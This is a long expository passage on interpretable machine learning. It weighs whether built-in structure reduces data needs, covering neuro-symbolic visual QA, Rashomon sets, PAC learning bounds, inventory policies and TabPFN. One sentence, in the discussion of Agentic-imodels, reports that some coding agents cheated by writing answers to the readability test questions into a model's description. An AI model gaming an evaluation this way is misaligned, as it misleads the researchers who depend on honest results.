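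Hong and colleagues also trained the models on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the images. NS-VQA performed well at every size, and they suggested this might be because it separates perception from reasoning. But a neural network called LCGN also did fairly well with less data, reaching about 49% accuracy with a tenth of the images and 55.4% with all of them. LCGN has some built-in structure, because it represents a scene as a graph of related objects, but it doesn't produce a program that a person could read. In this test, at least, a model could do fairly well with less data without being easier to understand.

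NS-VQA got 41.2% of the questions about stability right, less than the 43.5% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. The neural networks scored between 50.5% and 61.5%. PTR's program language has no rules for how furniture balances. It treats "stable" as just another label, so a network has to judge stability from the pixels and the program merely looks up the result. More data barely helped any of the models with physics. When Hong and colleagues supplied the true outlines and attributes, NS-VQA answered the conceptual and arithmetic questions perfectly but still did poorly on geometry and physics.

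Mao and colleagues also tested NS-CL on everyday photographs, which are harder still. They trained it on 63,509 images from VQS, a collection of questions about such photographs, and it did about as well as MAC and a simpler network. All three models had the full training set, so this test didn't measure whether NS-CL needs less data.

### From trained perception to general models

*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) restates the case more broadly. To follow the instruction "push the orange cylinder", a robot can learn "orange" and "cylinder" from images and "push" from robot data, and combine them, instead of needing examples of the whole instruction. The article gives NS-CL's lead with 10% of the data as 14%, which doesn't match the 30.5 points in the 2019 results. The main drawback, which the article acknowledges, is that many such systems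 rely on a program language that somebody has to define in advance.

Language models have reduced that effort. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) uses a system that reasons about CLEVR with 72 logical rules. One rule keeps an object at a "filter green" step if its colour is green. When the system can't handle a type of question, a language model generates the missing rules, and a few examples are enough to guide the model and check its output.

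General models can also replace the part of a system trained to perceive images. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, prompted models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe the image, then ran a fixed program on the description. With no task-specific training, this beat the best system they had trained for CLEVR by 15 points. The trained systems still did better on three of the other four tasks, by 11 to 31 points. The approach also still depends on data, because a general model has already learned from an enormous collection of text and images. Built-in structure therefore explains little of the saving in task-specific data.

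Built-in task structure can still make a general model more accurate. In *Vis2State*, Jin, Liu and Qian (2026) had the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash write down the facts of a visual puzzle, such as the positions of walls and boxes in a maze, and then write a program that solves the puzzle from those facts without access to the image. Its accuracy on 1,800 algorithmic puzzles rose from 82.3% to 97.8%. A person can correct a misplaced wall in the written facts without changing the program. The model chose which facts to record and wrote the program itself, so the task structure no longer came from a human expert. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), programs built on a general model's perceptions also beat dedicated reasoning models in all but one comparison, and used fewer tokens. Such programs don't guarantee sound reasoning. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out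 that a valid program can pass irrelevant evidence through plausible steps.

Whether a general model needs a program to count depends on the model and the picture. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash counted synthetic dots with 100% accuracy when answering directly, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 36%. Counting by colour in three-dimensional scenes is much harder. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked 12 models a separate question about each of 12 colours, and no model got all 12 counts right for any scene. Training one model on 800 examples raised its exact score on this task from 3.0% to 68.6%, so task-specific data can still make a large difference.

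Supporters now state the data claim more cautiously than Yi and colleagues did in 2018. Marra and colleagues call it "one research hypothesis" that encoding logical knowledge could reduce what a network has to learn, and so allow smaller models and less training data. They add that wrong or overly restrictive knowledge can worsen performance. They also say that models with built-in logical knowledge are typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the network's symbols mean what the people who wrote the rules intended.

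## The case that an accurate simple model usually exists

Someone building a neuro-symbolic system has to decide in advance which concepts matter and what a program may do with them. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, mostly works on problems where the concepts are already there, because the data come as a table. Each row is a loan applicant, a patient or a defendant, and each column has a name, such as "number of late payments". Rudin argues that for most such problems with noisy outcomes, a model that fits on a sheet of paper predicts about as well as a complicated one. If so, people can get a readable model without losing much accuracy or knowing the form of the rule before training.

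### Breiman's dilemma

The opposite view is usually traced to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in a 2001 essay that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, and had worked on both simple and complex methods. CART, a 1984 method he helped invent, grows a decision tree by adding one question at a time. He graded trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction. His random forests, which combine the answers of many trees, predict better but contain too many trees for a person to read at once.

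Rudin replies that Breiman was judging CART, one method of building decision trees, rather than decision trees in general. CART picks the question that looks best at each step and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree, so it may miss a more accurate tree of the same size. Breiman's other example of a simple model was linear regression, which is too rigid for many problems. For example, a linear model of reoffending requires risk to change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas the actual risk falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model (GAM) can follow that shape because it fits a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results. Rudin counts both GAMs and carefully optimised trees as simple.

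Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already made this point in a published comment on Breiman's essay. He reported that a scorecard, which adds up points for each characteristic, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports results on newer data from the same company, now called FICO. The task is to use 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether they will default on a loan. The ± figures show the variation across ten test sets.

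| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% (± 1.7) |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% (± 2.2) |
| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% (± 2.4) |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 73.1% (± 2.3) |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% (± 2.0) |

A single tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, scored about 72%, and a GAM using 11 of the variables scored 72.3%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organisers believed that no accurate readable model existed. The readable models are clearly competitive here, but results vary too much between test sets to rule out a difference of half a percentage point, which might matter to a large lender.

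### Many good models, some of them simple

Breiman also supplied the idea that Rudin uses against his dilemma. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the idea a precise form. Let F be a model class, L(f) the average loss of a model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. In classification, the loss can simply be the share of mistakes. For a tolerance θ, the *Rashomon set* is

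R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the best tree in a class misclassifies 28% of the examples and the tolerance is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the class that misclassifies at most 29%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the volume of this set divided by the volume of the whole class. For a finite class in which every model counts equally, the ratio is the fraction of models in the set.

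The link from many good models to simple ones is a packing argument. It involves a large class of complicated models with a simpler class inside it, and a distance that measures how much two models' outputs differ. It makes two assumptions:

- Every good complicated model has a simple model within some distance δ.
- The loss is smooth, so that moving a distance δ changes it by at most K × δ, for some constant K.

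The first assumption implies that a ball of radius δ around a good complicated model contains a simple model. If the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is also good. Smoothness leaves room for such balls. If the tolerance is five points and a complicated model is one point worse than the best, any change that makes it at most four points worse keeps it in the set. A large Rashomon set has room for several balls that don't overlap, and each contains a different simple model, so the set holds at least as many good simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it.

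The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. If every good complicated model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and that neighbour's loss is at most K × δ higher. When K × δ is within the tolerance, a good simple model exists however small the Rashomon set is, and a larger set mainly adds more good simple models to choose from.

General theory gives only weak support for that assumption. Trees can approximate almost any function, but they may have to be enormous. Semenova and colleagues cite a result about functions that, like a tree, are built from N constant pieces. On a fixed division of the input space, such a function can approximate a smooth function of d variables with an error at most proportional to N^(−1/d). With 20 variables, halving that bound takes about a million times as many pieces. A tree with a handful of leaves can do well only if the problem is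 much easier than the worst case, for instance because few of the variables matter.

Experiments provide evidence that real problems are often this easy. Semenova and colleagues took 38 public classification datasets and estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees of depth seven, meaning the share of those trees with accuracy within five points of the best. Where the ratio was largest, five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, came within about five points of one another in training and did nearly as well on new data. This suggests a quick test, in which similar accuracy from several standard methods indicates that a search for a readable model is likely to succeed.

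Even the large ratios were tiny, around 10^−37 percent, and the small ones were 10^−40 percent or less. If simple models were scattered at random among the complicated ones and 1% of a class of 100,000 were good, 526 simple models would have a 99% chance of including a good one. At a ratio of 10^−37 percent, it would take about 5 × 10^39 simple models. Luck therefore can't explain good simple models, which have to lie close to good complicated ones, as the packing argument assumes.

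### From noisy labels to smaller models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that many datasets have large Rashomon ratios because their outcomes are noisy. For example, two defendants with identical records may differ in whether they reoffend within two years because one of them finds a job. The explanation has four steps.

*Noise makes the loss more variable.* Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and noise flips each label with 20% probability. The model is now wrong on 26%, which is the 8% it still gets wrong plus the 18% it used to get right. The variance of a right-or-wrong score with error rate p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The proof assumes that fewer than half the labels flip and that the model class contains a model that does better than chance. Similar results hold for noise that differs between groups or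 is concentrated near the boundary between classes.

*More variance allows worse generalisation.* The gap between a good model's error on new data and its error in training has an upper limit, whose main term is

√( 2σ² × ln(M/α) / n )

Here σ² is the largest variance of the loss among the truly good models, M is the number of those models, n is the number of examples, and α is the accepted chance of failure. A higher limit allows more overfitting but doesn't prove that any occurs. On four real datasets, the gap did grow as the researchers added noise to the labels.

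*The analyst chooses a smaller class.* A sensible analyst does this when a model fails on held-out data. The researchers simulated this step by using cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data left out of training, to set the depth of a CART tree. As noise increased, the selected CART trees became shallower and the selected boosted models had fewer trees.

*A smaller class has a higher Rashomon ratio.* Allowing trees another level adds many more bad trees than good ones. The proof requires every leaf of every good tree to classify more points correctly than incorrectly, by at least a fraction θ of the whole dataset. Semenova and colleagues consider this typical in practice, but it is quite strict. A full tree of depth five has 32 leaves, so the condition can hold only if θ is about 3% or less. Their measurements are more convincing. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees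 grew from depth one to seven and as linear models grew from one variable to four.

The packing argument then applies again inside the smaller class, so an even simpler model may be just as good. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, the researchers prove a more direct link, in which random noise in the inputs acts like a stronger penalty that shrinks the class and raises the ratio.

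They also tested the effect of noise with the model class held fixed. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, made 25 noisy versions at each noise level, and listed all the good sparse trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees increased with noise.

Part of that increase is arithmetic. Randomly flipping a fraction ρ of the labels turns an error rate e into ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, which multiplies the difference in error between any two models by 1 − 2ρ. With 25% of the labels flipped, a tree that was eight points worse than the best model looks only four points worse, and falls within a five-point tolerance. Whether this matters depends on the source of the noise. If a clerk mistyped some of the outcomes, the tree is still eight points worse at predicting what really happened. But if the outcomes are partly random, as with reoffending, there are no noise-free outcomes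 to predict, and the real difference is four points. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between noise and the Rashomon effect rests mostly on experiments.

### What the noise argument says about data

A designer who builds in structure picks a small class of models because of what is known about the task, whereas the analyst in the noise argument picks one because the data contain too little information to support a large class. The main term of the bound depends on the variance divided by the number of examples, so if the number of good models stays the same, slightly more than twice as many examples make up for a rise in variance from 0.09 to 0.19. More data thus weakens the reason to choose a simple model, but a complicated model may still gain nothing from the extra data if the simple class has little approximation error.

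The four steps also don't require the smaller class to be readable, and the pair of networks with a billion weights each showed that it doesn't have to be. Readability comes from choosing to search among trees, scorecards and additive models. Noise and limited data help explain why that choice reduces accuracy only slightly, but needing little data does not make a model readable.

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, give a reason to prefer simple models that still applies when more data from the same source is available. Suppose risk in one hospital follows a straight-line trend plus a curved pattern. A second hospital has the same trend, but the curved pattern is only 40% as strong. A flexible model trained in the first hospital applies the pattern at full strength, while a linear model leaves it out. If the pattern's average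 squared size in the first hospital is 1, the flexible model's extra squared error in the second hospital is 0.6², or 0.36, and the linear model's is 0.4², or 0.16. In this simplified setting, the linear model has the smaller error whenever the pattern keeps less than half its strength. Lin and colleagues stress that a flexible model is better when the curved pattern is stable, and that a linear model does not protect against a change in the straight-line trend between hospitals.

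### Where complex models win

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, where the outcome is still partly random once the inputs are known. Recognising objects is not noisy in this sense, because a given photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. Rudin puts most computer vision and language tasks in the same category and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there. Two of the four steps above depend on noise, so the argument gives no reason to expect a small readable model that turns CLEVR's pixels into shapes and colours.

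Different methods can perform about equally well even when noise is low. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its labels have little noise, but almost any method does well because the digits are so distinct.

They also explain why imitating a trained model is harder than learning from real outcomes. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise, and a simpler copy will generally lose some accuracy. The same problem arises when fitting a tree to a trained, opaque driving policy. A tree trained on the original noisy data might be as accurate as the opaque model without matching its every decision. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin and colleagues would make readable models the default, except where a black box is 100% accurate, nobody needs a reason, or a readable model is impractical to build.

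Some tables are also hard for particular readable models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by interactions among many variables. A basic GAM adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so it can't represent the effect of a drug that helps only patients with a certain combination of age, weight and kidney function. A decision tree can represent it, but may need many leaves.

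### Do people misread simple models?

Statisticians often object that simple models are easy to misinterpret. Someone who sees a scorecard deduct points for recent credit enquiries may conclude that enquiries cause default. A coefficient measures a causal effect only under strong assumptions about which variables the model includes and how they combine. Lipton's example of vaccination and flu risk showed that even the sign of a coefficient can depend on the other inputs.

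The Rashomon effect strengthens this objection. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time in the FICO data and measured how much each model's loss increased. Scrambling the variable for how heavily a person uses revolving credit raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but didn't change the two-layer additive model's loss. The two models are about equally accurate, yet people reading them would disagree about whether that variable matters.

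Rudin replies that interpretability and causality are separate topics. A scorecard's points show exactly how it reaches a prediction, even if they don't identify causes. For example, past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them. For causal questions, Rudin recommends other methods, such as comparing people who are almost identical except for one variable. To find out which variables matter, researchers can measure each variable's importance across all the good models instead of relying on one.

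This answers the objection in principle, though people can still read causes into coefficients. Rudin's experience also suggests that a visible coefficient can help people correct mistakes. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York City, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read and comment on the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team fix problems in the data.

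### Finding readable models in 2026

A good simple model may exist and still be hard to find. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 decision trees of depth four. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, a method that lists nearly all the good ones without trying every tree. It scores a tree by its number of mistakes plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, so an extra leaf has to prevent enough mistakes to offset its penalty. For each possible question, a fast approximate method estimates the best score that a tree starting with that question could reach. PRAXIS drops the question if the estimated score is too poor, and otherwise repeats the process on each branch. It can miss a good tree when an estimate is too pessimistic, but Heile and colleagues found that it regularly recovered almost all the good trees, using far less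 time and memory than earlier methods.

After training, people can use such a list to apply what they know about the task. For example, where the data don't determine which tree to use, a lender could keep only the trees in which more late payments never reduce the predicted risk.

A broader comparison still shows something like Breiman's conflict. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 standard methods on 65 datasets with numerical outcomes, using at most 1,000 rows from each. To test readability, a language model was given a printed description of each fitted model and asked questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. The most accurate method was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many other tables, whose newest version leads the rankings in *TabPFN-3* (2026). TabPFN passed 17% of the readability tests, against 69% for ordinary linear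 regression. The most readable methods ranked well down the list for accuracy. However, *Agentic-imodels* measured accuracy by average rank, which doesn't show how large the differences were, and none of the 16 methods was a fully optimised tree.

They then had coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, repeatedly redesign the methods. One result, HingeEBM, nearly matched TabPFN's accuracy rank and passed 71% of the readability tests. But its printed equation uses straight-line slopes to approximate the curves that make the predictions. Someone who follows the equation exactly will not always get the model's answer, so the equation is partly a post hoc explanation. Some agents also cheated by writing answers to the test questions into a model's description. The reader in these tests was a language model, so user experiments are still needed to find out how well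 people would do.

Language models can also write the readable model. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system built on SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. In each round, CLIPPER selects up to 100 training examples, favouring those that its existing rules handle badly. A language model writes one new rule as a few lines of code, such as a set of conditions that suggest a high income. CLIPPER then checks the rule against all the training data and gives it a weight. SLIPPER works in the same way but finds its rules by mechanical search. CLIPPER's finished rules run without a language model.

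The table shows average error rates on seven datasets. SLIPPER searched all the training examples, while CLIPPER's language model received its samples and could also query how many examples a condition covered.

| Training examples | CLIPPER | SLIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |

CLIPPER did better than SLIPPER with little data and worse with more. Another version, which also received the best single conditions from SLIPPER's search, fell behind only at 2,000 examples. These results compare one rule learner with another, so they don't show whether rules can match an opaque model.

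Kumar and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's advantage to background knowledge. When they replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes, its average error at 250 examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. With real names, the language model can predict which facts will matter, so it supplies some of the task structure that a human expert would otherwise provide. Despite this knowledge, CLIPPER's models were slightly longer than SLIPPER's with 2,000 training examples, averaging 9.6 rules compared with 8.9.

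## The case that data needs and readability are separate: learning theory

Rudin's scorecards and CLIPPER's rules are readable because their designers chose to search among scorecards and rules. Sceptics of the link between data and readability argue that this choice need not affect how much data the search requires. Their best evidence comes from learning theory, which has exact results on how many examples are enough. These results depend on how many different models a method could return and how often each one is wrong, not on whether a person can follow the models.

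### How many examples are enough

Suppose an office grants a benefit by a fixed, unpublished rule, and a charity wants to work out the rule from past decisions. The charity has a list H of |H| candidate rules, which includes the office's own rule. It collects N past cases at random, crosses out every candidate that gets a case wrong, and adopts any one of the rules left. It will tolerate a rule that is wrong on up to a fraction ε of future cases, and it accepts a chance δ of adopting a rule that is wrong more often than that.

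Lecture notes from Princeton University derive how large N has to be.

A candidate rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all cases. Its chance of getting one random case right is below 1 − ε, so its chance of getting N random cases all right is below (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 0.1, a bad rule has at most about a 12% chance of getting 20 cases all right and at most about a 0.13% chance for 63 cases.

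The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × (1 − ε)^N.

*The number of cases.* Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), that chance is also at most |H| × e^(−εN). It is no more than δ whenever

N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The guarantee applies equally to every surviving rule, so if several survive, the charity can adopt the easiest one to read without collecting more data, much as a lender can choose within a Rashomon set.

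### Knowing which facts matter

Suppose the office records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and the charity knows that the rule joins some of them with "and", such as "is over 65 and lives alone and does not own a home". The rule can require a "yes" for a fact, require a "no", or leave the fact out, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, candidate rules. This case appears as an exercise in notes from the University at Buffalo. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the calculation is (21.97 + 3.00) / 0.1, so about 250 cases are enough.

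If a retired official tells the charity that only age, household and home ownership matter, the list shrinks to 27 rules (3^3), and about 63 cases are enough. Weaker advice also helps. If the official remembers that the rule uses at most three facts but not which ones, 9,921 candidates remain and the charity needs about 122 cases.

| What the charity knows | Candidates | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
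| An "and" rule over 20 facts | 3,486,784,401 | 250 |
| At most three of the 20 facts matter | 9,921 | 122 |
| Which three facts matter | 27 | 63 |

This is the part of the argument for built-in structure that concerns data. The Buffalo notes state that the more a learner knows about the rule in advance, the smaller the class of candidate rules and the lower the error. The reduction in data is modest for the amount of knowledge involved, though. Ruling out one irrelevant fact divides the number of candidates by three but reduces the number of training cases needed by only about 11, because the formula contains the logarithm of the number of candidates.

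### Twenty-seven networks

Instead of short rules, the 27 candidates could be neural networks like the unreadable pair described earlier, each with a billion fixed weights. If one of them reproduces the office's decisions exactly, the number of cases needed is still 63, because the first step of the proof used only how often a candidate is wrong and the second used only how many candidates there are. Choosing among these networks takes about a quarter as many cases as choosing among the 3.5 billion "and" rules, each of which fits in a sentence or two. Comparing readability requires a different measure, such as how much computation it takes to explain a model's decisions.

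The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a more extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers every possible classification program and, given n examples, considers only those numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. The program for m = 3 is number 7.6 trillion, and the number for m = 5 has 2,185 digits, so most of these programs must be extremely long. But with 100 examples there are only 25 of them, and the chance that any of them with an error rate of 10% or more fits all 100 examples is below 0.07%. Shalizi concludes that this guarantee comes entirely from restricting the search, not from the simplicity of the rules.

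Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who made this point in 1978. Pearl wrote that simplicity was only incidental to results of this kind, and that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same result.

Simplicity does reduce the need for data in one way. Few rules have short descriptions, so a learner restricted to short rules searches a small class and needs fewer examples. Notes from the University of Washington give a bound on how many. At the tolerances used above, each extra bit of permitted length adds about seven examples to the bound, which is about 307 for a limit of 40 bits. But a learner that needs few examples may still use long rules, as Shalizi's example shows.

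### Where a short list comes from

The example with 27 networks may be too artificial to matter. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2018), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used a similar construction to argue that the usual argument for preferring simple hypotheses would equally justify preferring complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" method is not well defined in general. A learner can always start with the shortest descriptions, but if descriptions can be any length, there is no longest one to start from.

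Their more important objection is to the assumption that the list contains a perfect rule. A small class of complicated rules is useful only if it contains the right rule or something close to it, and picking such a class takes knowledge. They describe a learner who knows that the right rule's number follows a formula built from a special family of primes and the Riemann zeta function. That learner could learn from few examples, but nobody ever has such knowledge. Someone who knows very little can still start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until something fits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis see this as a practical reason to search simpler rules first, but they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

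The objection is good when people build a class from their own knowledge. They usually hold this knowledge as statements about named things, such as "slow down before a bend", so their classes tend to contain models they can read. This probably explains why Zhu's driving policies had both benefits. The expert's knowledge made the class small and supplied the names, though neither effect depends on the other.

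A short list can also exist without expert knowledge, as when a hospital is choosing among 27 commercial diagnostic systems. The companies trained the systems on other people's records, and the hospital needs its own records only to choose between them. The total data behind the chosen system could be enormous, but the hospital supplies only a small share of it. The hospital may still be unable to understand any of the systems.

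### When no candidate is perfect

The hospital can't assume that any of its 27 systems is always right. Other University of Washington notes give a bound for this situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system that does best on the hospital's records has an expected error no more than

2 × √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) )

above that of the best system on the list. To keep this gap within ten percentage points at the same δ, the hospital needs about 1,397 records. For the 3.5 billion "and" rules the figure is about 5,133.

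Without the assumption that one candidate is perfect, choosing well takes many more records. The charity could eliminate a rule after a single mistake, but the hospital has to estimate and compare error rates, and chance differences between similar systems average out only over many records. Because N is under a square root, halving the gap takes four times as many records. The formula still doesn't include the readability of the candidates.

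These figures are upper limits that hold no matter what process generates the data. Sterkenburg notes that such guarantees can be far too pessimistic for real problems, where people can often rule out the worst cases. The limits are more useful for comparing classes than for deciding how much data to collect.

Most models have weights that can take any value on a continuous scale, so their classes are infinite and |H| can't be a simple count. The usual solution is to count the different ways the class can label a given set of examples (Schapire and Wu, 2018, *COS 511*, Princeton lecture notes). For instance, a rule that labels points "yes" above a cut-off has infinitely many possible cut-offs, but they produce only N + 1 patterns of labels on N distinct points. This count can be small for a class with many adjustable numbers, and it can be as large as possible for a class with just one, as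 in the earlier example of the sine rule.

### Two numbers or fifty-two

Yaqi Xie, Will Ma and Linwei Xin, who study operations management, found a practical example in inventory control. A shop sells a product over T periods, say 52 weeks. Each week it looks at its stock, decides how much to order, and then sees how much customers want. Unsold units cost money to store, and running out costs money in lost or delayed sales. The shop has N past demand sequences, each a full year long, and wants a policy that will keep its average weekly cost low in future years. Xie, Ma and Xin compare three classes of policy:

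- *One base-stock level, S.* The shop orders enough each week to bring its stock up to S. If S is 100 and it has 62 units, it orders 38.
- *Two numbers, (s, S).* The shop orders only when stock has fallen to s or below, and then orders up to S. With s at 40 and S at 100, it orders nothing at 62 units and orders 65 when it has 35. This suits a shop that pays a fixed charge for each delivery.
- *A separate base-stock level for each period.* The shop might aim for 60 units in a quiet week of January and 180 in the week before Christmas.

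For each class, they prove a limit on the generalisation error, meaning the difference between a policy's average cost on the N past sequences and its expected cost on new ones.

| Policy class | Numbers to learn when T = 52 | The limit shrinks in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | √(1/N) |
| (s, S) | 2 | about √(log T / N) |
| A level for each period | 52 | √(1/N) |

The policy with 52 parameters has a better rate than the policy with two. Anyone who estimated data needs by counting parameters, as Zhu and colleagues did when arguing for structured policies, would have expected the reverse.

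A simplified case, in which stock never carries over from one week to the next, shows why the 52 levels do so well. Each level is then a separate problem with N observations, one per year, and its error is roughly proportional to √(1/N). The policy's cost is an average over the weeks, and averaging 52 errors of that size does not produce a larger one.

A single level needs far less data if the weeks are independent, because the shop can then learn it from all 52 weeks of every year. But CUHK Business School's *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, the announcement of a talk on an earlier version of the work, emphasises that the theorems do not assume independence over time. If a product sells well all year or badly all year, the shop learns little more from a whole year than from a single week, so N years amount to about N observations for either policy.

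The (s, S) policy is harder to learn from data because a tiny change in one number can alter the rest of the year. If stock falls to 40, the shop orders at once when s is 40 but waits when s is 39, and every later order may move too. After each order, the next one comes when total sales since then reach the gap S − s, so the timing of orders depends on how that gap compares with total sales over each run of consecutive weeks. A year contains 1,378 such runs, and each is another point at which a slightly different gap could fit the past data better by luck. The number of runs grows roughly with the square of T, but a longer year has only a small effect because, as with the charity's rules, only the logarithm of the number of possible behaviours matters.

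The advantage in the table is also small. The square root of ln 52 is about 2, and the rates omit constant factors that could easily cancel that difference. Xie, Ma and Xin describe the errors of the two classes as comparable. The rates also apply to a cost scaled to a fixed range, so an error of 0.05 on that scale could matter far more to one shop than to another.

All three kinds of policy are readable, because every number has a clear meaning and a shop assistant could work out any order by hand, though a list of 52 levels takes longer to read than one or two. The inventory results show that the length of a readable policy doesn't reliably indicate how much data it needs. They don't show that an unreadable policy can need little data. The example with 27 networks does show this, but only in principle.

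### When a restricted class wins

The theorems above limit only estimation error, so one class can still be better than another with the same rate. A single base-stock level also has approximation error, because it can't change with the seasons however many years of data the shop has.

A small calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose average demand varies over the year with a standard deviation of 10 units from week to week, and actual demand scatters around each week's average with a standard deviation of 20. Let the cost be the squared difference between stock and demand, with no stock carried over, so that the best level for each week is its average demand. The shop sets its levels to the averages it has seen. A single level then has an approximation error of 10², or 100, because it ignores the seasons. If the weeks are independent, its estimation error is 400/(52N), since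 it averages over 52N weeks. The 52 separate levels have no approximation error but an estimation error of 400/N. (With a squared cost, estimation error falls in proportion to 1/N and not √(1/N), but the trade-off works in the same way.)

| Years of data | Extra cost with one level | Extra cost with 52 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.7 | 400.0 |
| 3 | 102.6 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 101.9 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 100.8 | 40.0 |

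The single level is better for the first three years, and the 52 levels are better from the fourth year on. If the seasonal differences were half as large, the approximation error would be 25 and the single level would be better for the first fifteen years. The single level's early advantage also depends on the weeks being independent. If demand were high or low for whole years at a time, its estimation error would also be 400/N, and it would be worse from the start.

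Xie, Ma and Xin's simulations support the same conclusion. With little data, a shop may do better with a simpler class of policies, even when it knows the class doesn't contain the best policy, because the simpler class overfits less. The researchers call this "learning less is more". According to the talk announcement, it doesn't take many samples before the more complex policy is preferable.

A restricted class therefore does better than a broader one when data are scarce, the restriction removes a lot of estimation error, and the class is close enough to the truth to add little approximation error. Learning theory can't establish the last condition in advance. Sterkenburg cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every class does badly in some situations where another class does well.

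### Base stock inside a neural network

Inventory theory can also narrow what an opaque model learns without making all of it readable. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, a group that includes Ma and Xin, used the base-stock idea to constrain neural networks that learn from reward how much to order. An ordinary network of this kind outputs the order directly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the constrained network outputs a target level instead, and a fixed formula computes the order:

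order = max(0, target − stock already in the pipeline)

The network no longer has to learn that a shop with more goods on the way should order less. The survey reports that, with the base-stock formula, the researchers had to try 11 combinations of training settings instead of 17 before one learning method beat a strong rival, and 7 instead of 32 for another. The rival trains a policy by following the effect of each order through a simulation. Alibaba now uses a network with this constraint and one other for all the replenishment the project covers on its shopping platform Tmall, and holds less stock for the same level of service.

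These tuning figures count attempts at training, not examples, so they don't show that the constrained network needed less data. It did become easier to read in one respect, because an operator can see that an order of 38 units is a target of 100 minus a pipeline of 62. But the target still comes out of a neural network, and the operator can't tell from the formula why it is 100 and not 80.

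## The case that data needs and readability are separate: opaque models that learn from few examples

Unlike the 27 imaginary, unreadable networks on the charity's list, TabPFN is a real neural network. It can make good predictions from a table of a few hundred rows, but nobody can yet follow how it gets from the rows to the prediction. It passed only 17% of Singh and colleagues' readability tests.

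### One network for every table

People normally train a new model for each table of data. The company Prior Labs trains TabPFN once, and users then apply it to their own tables without changing its weights. TabPFN is a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each part of the input can use information from the other parts.

TabPFN-3, the version from May 2026, learned only from artificial tables. Its technical report, *TabPFN-3*, describes the program that makes them. The program picks a number of rows and columns and draws a random, loop-free graph of causes and effects. For each row, it fills the variables that have no causes with random numbers, then computes the others from their causes, using randomly chosen formulas and some noise. Finally, it picks one variable as the outcome and some of the others as columns.

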